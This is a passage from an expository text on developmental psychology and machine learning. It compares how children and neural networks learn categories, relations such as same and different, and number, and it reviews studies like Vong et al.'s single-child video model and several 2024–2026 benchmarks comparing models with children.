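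In 2019, Alexandra Carstensen and colleagues found further evidence for a learned expectation. Three-year-olds in China passed the test with the musical toy, and performance improved with age, with no dip. When the evidence fitted both an object and a relation, Chinese children tended to choose the relation and American children the object. The researchers suggest that American children grow up with more emphasis on objects, for example in how adults talk to them. If so, the habit of focusing on objects, which helps children learn their names, may make relations harder to notice.

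Children may achieve some early successes by noticing how varied the items are, without understanding *same* and *different*. Shivaram (2026) discusses a finding that three- and four-year-olds fail to match cards by *same* and *different* when each card has two items, but succeed when it has 16. Entropy, a measure of variety, is 0 for any number of identical items, 1 bit for two different items and 4 bits for 16 different ones. The difference in variety between *same* and *different* cards is therefore much greater with 16 items, and a child could notice it without comparing any particular pair. This explains the 16-item results better than it explains toddlers' success with two blocks.

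### When comparison has too little to work with

A child may know how to do something but be unable to use that knowledge for anything else. The psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith proposed that children first master a skill and then re-encode the underlying knowledge in several steps, until they can use it in other skills and put it into words. She called this *representational redescription*.

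Karmiloff-Smith's research on drawing gives an example. Children of about five can draw a house quickly and well. When asked to draw a house that doesn't exist, they mostly changed the size or shape of its parts or left something out. Children of 8 to 10 also moved parts around and added parts from other things, such as wings. She concluded that the younger children had a fixed routine for drawing houses, while the older ones could treat the parts separately. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because the younger children may have been less sure what the odd request meant.

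Re-encoding can also make a child temporarily worse at a task. Karmiloff-Smith and Bärbel Inhelder gave children blocks to balance on a narrow support, some with a hidden weight at one end. Four-year-olds balanced them by feeling which way each block tipped. Six-year-olds often placed every block at its middle and said the weighted ones couldn't be balanced. They had apparently formed the general idea that things balance at the centre, and followed it despite what they could feel. By about eight, children could take the weight into account.

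In this account, unlike the shared-content account, abstraction can start from a single skill, which a child redescribes after mastering it, without comparing it with others. The two accounts fit together well, because knowledge that a child can use only within separate skills is hard to compare. A child may need to be able to think about "do not eat" and "do not touch" outside their own routines before noticing that both are about getting hurt.

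Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist, argues that some concepts require more than comparing examples. Infants can keep track of up to three or four individual objects and roughly estimate larger quantities. At six months, for example, they can tell 8 dots from 16 but not from 12. Neither ability lets them represent exactly seven. Comparing seven apples with seven claps would not help, because they cannot yet represent what the two have in common.

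According to Carey, children acquire number concepts by learning new symbols. They first learn to recite "one, two, three, four, five" as little more than a rhyme, and may hand over a random handful when asked for three. They learn what "one" means first, then "two" some months later, and then "three". Often between the ages of three and a half and four, they notice that each word in the list means one more object than the word before it. They can then use the list to work out what words like "seven" mean, which they could already say but not use.

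In Carey's theory, the child has to compare the order of the number words with the sizes of the sets. But the child needs these symbols first, so sorting objects alone would not be enough. Lance Rips and colleagues objected that what the child has seen would fit other systems just as well, such as one that starts again after a certain number, like the hours on a clock. To rule these out, the child might already need the idea that numbers keep going. It is also unclear how much children understand when they begin to count correctly. Many who can hand over exactly six objects still can't say how many there will be if someone adds one more.

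## Where do children and trained networks come apart?

A child who can hand over exactly six objects may still not know how many there would be with one more, so whether the child seems to understand *six* depends on the test. The same is true of networks, so a gap in scores between a child and a network is hard to interpret. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) addresses this problem with a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between what a learner knows (competence) and what it does when tested (performance).

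Babies probably expect things to fall, since they look longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. They drop their toys anyway, probably because they have poor control of their hands. Allowing for physical limits like this can also confirm that two learners differ. Chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language instead. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but not the grammar.

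### What makes a comparison fair

One way to make the comparison fairer is to give the network a human limitation. Tiny changes to a photograph can make an image network label a cat as a dog, although people notice nothing. But the network receives exact pixel values, while human eyes lose fine detail. When researchers put a model of the retina in front of several networks, the changes that still fooled the networks added doglike features to the cat. People who saw the altered pictures briefly also took them for dogs.

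Giving people a machine's limitation can also help when comparing the two. Networks have confidently labelled meaningless patterns as crossword puzzles or armadillos. These networks can only output labels from a fixed list, which has no option for a picture that merely looks a bit like a crossword puzzle. When people had to choose from the same kind of list, they picked the networks' labels more often than they would have by chance.

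In other cases, each learner needs its own version of the task. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small piece of a photograph, but below a certain size their accuracy drops suddenly. Networks' accuracy also dropped suddenly when researchers used pieces found by testing networks. It fell gradually on pieces found by testing people, which had suggested that networks recognise objects differently.

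Nine image networks learned to tell whether one shape was inside another, but they performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. Neither eyesight nor the format of the answers could explain the failure, so Firestone considered it a deep difference between people and the networks.

All three conditions concern the test itself, but in studies of concept learning, earlier experience also matters. A five-year-old has had five years of seeing, handling and naming things, while a network with random weights has had no training, so the two aren't equal even if they are shown the same six examples.

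### One label or six

In *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, Qiu and Leong (2026) tried to give children and a network the same lesson. Over video calls, 24 children aged 5 to 7 learned six made-up categories with names such as "modi" and "zorg". Each category was defined by the shape, size or surface pattern of its objects.

For each category, a child saw six pairs of objects for six seconds each. Some pairs contained two modis, and others contained a modi and something else. The experimenter labelled one, three or all six pairs, saying either that both objects were modis or that only the one in a square was. For the remaining pairs, the experimenter said only "Look at these!" The child then had to pick out the modis from 12 new objects, half of which were modis.

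The pairs also differed in how easy they were to compare. In well-aligned pairs, a modi and a non-modi differed only in the feature that mattered, while two modis shared that feature but had different colours. In poorly aligned pairs, a modi and a non-modi differed in other ways too, and two modis also shared a colour, which made it harder to see what else they had in common. If children learn by structural alignment, the well-aligned pairs should help them more.

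The researchers used a convolutional network, which detects the same small patterns anywhere in an image. It went through the pairs 200 times, and they averaged its results over 20 random starting points. The table shows the scores for one label and for six.

| Feature | Labelled pairs | Children, well aligned | Network, well aligned | Children, poorly aligned | Network, poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
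| Shape | 1 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Shape | 6 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Pattern | 1 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Pattern | 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Size | 1 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Size | 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 1.00 |

With one label and well-aligned pairs, the children found every member of the shape categories, while the network did barely better than guessing. With six labels and poorly aligned pairs, the network was perfect on size, while the children found fewer than half of the members. A researcher who ran only one of these conditions could have concluded that the children were far better than the network, or the reverse, depending on the condition.

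The children's and the network's scores also depended on different factors. Poor alignment lowered the children's scores by about 20 percentage points overall, though it did little harm when shape was the relevant feature. Extra labels had no reliable effect on the children's scores. They did help the network learn pattern, and they helped it learn shape when the pairs were well aligned but not when they were poorly aligned.

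On unlabelled pairs, the network received more information than the children did. It got a signal for whether the two objects belonged to the same category, while the children heard only "Look at these!" If a pair contains a large object and a small one that are otherwise identical, the signal "different" shows that size matters. In the condition with one label, the network therefore had category information about all six pairs, and the children had it about one. This makes the children's perfect score on shape more impressive and the network's lead on size with one label harder to interpret. With six labels, however, both learners had full information, and the network still led when the pairs were poorly aligned.

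The scoring differed too. The children's score is the share of the six modis that they found, ignoring wrong choices. A child who picked all 12 objects would score 1.00, but a network that accepted everything would score 0.50. Because each child learned only six categories, each of the children's figures comes from about eight children.

The children also knew a lot before they started. Many children have a shape bias by the age of three, so these children were likely to guess that "modi" referred to a shape, while the network had to work out what mattered from six pairs. Qiu and Leong leave testing networks with earlier training to future work. They recommend comparing how each learner's scores change between conditions instead of comparing average accuracy. That seems right, but even those changes could partly reflect the unequal signals and experience.

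### Learning from one child's video

Another approach is to train a network on some of a child's experience and see how much it learns. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video from a head-mounted camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video provided 600,000 still frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, and covered about 1% of the child's waking hours in that period.

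One part of the network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each utterance. Training raised the cosine similarity between frames and utterances that occurred together and lowered it for those that didn't. Nobody indicated which word went with which object, so the network could learn "ball" only because people tended to mention a ball when one was in view.

To test a word, the researchers gave the network four pictures and took the one most similar to the word as its answer. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

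| Network | Frames from the child's video, 22 concepts | Objects on a white background, 64 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the child's video and speech | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| Trained with frames and utterances shuffled | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| Trained with a random, fixed vision part | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned web images | 66.7% | 99.4% |

The shuffled version shows that the network relied on which words and sights occurred together. In the child's own surroundings, it performed almost as well as CLIP, a much more widely trained network. It did much worse on photographs in an unfamiliar style, although it scored above 50% for 16 of the 64 concepts. The words for some of these concepts had occurred only three times in the training data.

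The network mistakenly connected "hand" with sand because people around the child mentioned hands mainly while the child was playing with sand. A child in the same sandpit could also have noticed what the adult was looking at or pointing to, which co-occurrence leaves out.

The study shows that a learner can pick up many first words without any mechanism specific to learning words, but not that children learn them this way. The network learned from still frames, went over them many times, and received written words with the boundaries already marked. All its data came from one child, whose choices helped the network because the camera pointed wherever the child turned.

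In *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025) then examined the vision part of the same network. They used CLIP to label each unit with the word that best fitted the pictures that activated it. Some of the labels, such as "rug", were missing from the speech in the training data. To check these labels, they showed the network four photographs of objects and counted it as correct if, for example, the "rug" unit was most active for the rug.

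| Network | Categories named in the speech | Categories not named |
|---|---|---|
| Child's video and speech, matching pictures to words | 36.2% | Not possible |
| Child's video and speech, using single units | 79.5% | 76.8% |
| Child's video without speech, using single units | 77.5% | 78.0% |

The network could therefore distinguish many kinds of object that it failed to match with the right words. Speech apparently contributed little to this ability, since a network trained on the same video without speech did about as well.

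These percentages somewhat overstate the networks' performance. The method can test a category only if it finds a unit for it, and it found units for fewer than half of the 200 categories. It also found units for about 28% of the categories in a network whose vision part had random weights, so a label is weak evidence by itself. The method used CLIP to choose the units, partly with photographs from the same collection as the test. Some labels were plainly wrong. The network also had fewer units for whole objects and scenes than one trained on ImageNet's much more varied photographs.

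Even so, the comparison with and without speech is good evidence that a learner can form visual categories without names for them or a separate task for each. This agrees with the infant brain-imaging study, in which a network trained without labels developed features like those of infants. The network still had a task of a kind, because its training rewarded it for representing different versions of the same image similarly.

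Neither study tested a category like *dangerous* or a relation like *same*, so it is unclear how far these findings extend to abstract concepts. A network that groups similar-looking things will group rugs, but bleach and a hot stove look different even though both are dangerous. Labels or tasks may still be necessary to learn concepts whose examples don't look alike.

### Applying a relation to new objects

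Direct tests of relations began with much older models than those in use today. Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues (2024), in *KiVA*, gave children aged three to five, adults and several AI models visual analogies with everyday objects. In each, an object changed in colour, size, number or orientation, and the question was how a new object would look after the same change. The researchers split the problem into three steps:

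1. Say what changed, for example the number of objects.
2. Say how it changed, for example that one more appeared.
3. Choose the picture that shows the same change in a new object.

The best model, OpenAI's o1, usually identified what had changed but was weaker at the other two steps. It did better with colour and size than with number, rotation and reflection, and no model matched three-year-olds on number or reflection. These scores are now out of date, but the steps are still useful because they show where a model goes wrong. If a model can't detect that one object was added, its wrong final answer is weak evidence about whether it can apply a rule to something new.

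A model's poor vision can also be mistaken for poor reasoning. In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected 388 questions that depend on vision and need little language, such as following a line through a tangle. In January 2026, the best model they tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 49.7% right, about 20 points behind six-year-olds, while adults got 94.1%. On the tangled lines, adults got 89.5% and Gemini 13.2%. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, so the results are better evidence of what such tests measure than of what current models can do.

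*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany on the same six tasks. The models included three commercial ones (GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash) and a range of smaller ones that anyone can download, such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. Models did well on vocabulary, sentences and maths. They did worse at completing a three-by-three grid of pictures that follows a pattern, and were close to chance at mental rotation, which involves choosing which of two shapes is a rotated version of a third and not its mirror image.

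The researchers also compared the mistakes that models and children made. In maths, sentence understanding and reasoning about other people's beliefs, the smallest models' answers were most like those of the least able children, while larger models' answers were most like those of more able children. But within a task, the questions that were hard for models only modestly matched those that were hard for children. Children did relatively better than models at addition and relatively worse at fractions. The hardest maths questions for the models required counting things in a picture.

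*Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, October 2026) makes the most direct comparison with the research on children. It uses a version of the task that Christie and Gentner gave preschoolers. A model sees two sample pictures, both labelled, say, "XXX". One might show a small circle, a large one and another small one, and the other the same pattern in triangles. The model then has to choose another "XXX" from two pictures. One shows the pattern in squares, which neither sample contained, and the other shows objects from the samples in a different pattern.

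Another version tested number. The samples might be three red squares and three blue triangles, and the model had to choose between three green circles and five red squares. The table shows how often some of the commercial models chose the relational match.

| Model | Pattern, direct answer | Pattern, after step-by-step reasoning | Number, direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 99% |
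| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 99.8% | 82.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5% | 99.9% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.2% | 83.4% | Not tested |

To recognise the pattern small, large, small, a model has to register that the first and last objects are the same size and the middle one is not. So the difficulty with *same* and *different* that seemed fundamental in 2020 was not a limit of neural networks in general. The leading models in the table date from early 2026, and later models may also do better on number.

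The smaller commercial models often chose the familiar objects instead, as young children do. Minegishi and colleagues say the change from small to large models resembles children's development. It does, but only loosely. In the InternVL3 family, the two smallest models chose the relation 50% of the time, apparently because they had no preference. The next size up chose it only 29% of the time, and the largest 100%. These models are separate networks, not one network at different ages. The study also tested no children, so nobody knows how children of each age would do with these shapes.

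Models that tended to choose objects generally chose the relation more often when each picture had more objects. One InternVL3 model chose the relation 10% of the time with two objects per picture and 83% of the time with 20. The models might simply be responding to how varied the objects are, as children may do with the 16-item cards.

In two larger models from another family, Qwen3.5, the early layers represented each sample as more like the picture with the same objects, and the later layers represented it as more like the picture with the same relation. The smallest Qwen3.5 model did not show this shift. When the researchers disabled the three attention heads that contributed most to choosing the relation in a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model, its accuracy fell from 100% to chance (50%) when it answered directly, but stayed at 100% when it reasoned step by step. The model therefore had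 two ways to reach the answer, one of which used words. Children's success at matching relations also depends partly on language, as with the familiar family names in the sticker game, but it is unclear whether words help them in a similar way.

### Which causes have researchers tested?

Children and networks differ in so many ways that comparing their scores can't show which difference matters. Researchers can change one thing in a network's training to see whether it matters, at least for that network. The table sorts the likely causes by how much evidence there is from such experiments.

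| Possible cause | What differs | Evidence from changing a network |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of data | Children see the same things from many angles, in one small part of the world | Strong for shape and texture |
| Amount of data | Large networks get far more words and pictures | Weak, because the kind of data usually changes too |
| Starting biases | Children may begin with expectations about objects and names | Partial |
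| Goals | Children want things from the world, and networks reduce a loss | Partial |
| Active exploration | Children choose what to look at and handle | None in these comparisons |
| Social teaching | Adults point, look and adjust what they say | Indirect |

The clearest difference is in the use of shape. If a picture shows a cat with the skin of an elephant, people call it a cat, but most image networks once classified it as an elephant. Firestone describes how researchers repainted training photographs in the styles of other images, so that texture no longer indicated what an object was. Networks trained on these pictures came to rely on shape. Distorting the colours of ordinary training images or blurring them had the same effect. The networks had always been able to use shape, but their earlier training did little to encourage it.

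The convolutional network's poor scores on shape in the modi experiment may have the same explanation. Qiu and Leong also mention a finding that simple networks can acquire a shape bias from three or four examples, much as Linda Smith's 17-month-olds did from a few categories. Nobody has yet given the modi lessons to a network trained this way. If such a network matched the children with one label, most of the difference in shape learning would come from experience.

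The effect of data quantity is harder to isolate. CLIP trained on about 10,000 times as many captions as there were utterances in the child's video, but its pictures were also far more varied. Training a network on a sample of web images with only as many captions as the child's data has utterances would help separate the two. If that network recognised objects on white backgrounds well, variety would matter more than quantity.

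The evidence on starting biases is mixed. Vong and colleagues' network learned many words without any built-in expectation that a name refers to a whole object or that different words have different meanings. So a learner can begin learning words without such biases, although children may have them and learn faster as a result. It is also hard to tell which biases children start with, since some, like the American three-year-olds' preference for objects over relations, may come from experience.

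The comparison of networks trained with and without speech in effect compared two goals. Only one network had to match pictures with utterances, but the two recognised objects about equally well. These goals are much more like each other than like those of a child, who wants to reach the biscuit, avoid the stove and get an adult's attention. Firestone suggests that learning to classify objects may not be enough to make a network see the world as people do. This is a plausible conjecture, and it matters a great deal for concepts like *dangerous*, which depend on what things can do to the learner.

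The role of active exploration is also conjecture. A toddler who turns a cup over chooses which side to see next, while a network that learns from the toddler's video cannot choose what it sees. Tan and colleagues point out that some specialised vision networks are good at mental rotation, so a network can have this ability without ever having handled an object. The lack of exploration therefore may not explain the models' trouble with it. A better test would let one network choose its own views of objects and train a second network, with different starting weights, on the same views. Those views would be matched only to what the first network had yet to learn. If the first network learned more, that would show that choosing its own views helps a network learn, even when the data are the same.

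A comparison by Vong and colleagues hints at how much social teaching could help. They compared their network with classifiers trained on frames with a direct label for each object, and estimated that one direct label was worth at least seven ordinary utterances. An adult who points at a ball and says "ball" may give a child something close to a direct label. However, the researchers supplied those labels, so the estimate shows the value of knowing what a word refers to, not how much of that knowledge children get from adults. One could test the role of social cues by retraining the network on the child's video with added information about where the adult was looking or pointing. If the network confused hands with sand because it lacked these cues, it should stop doing so.
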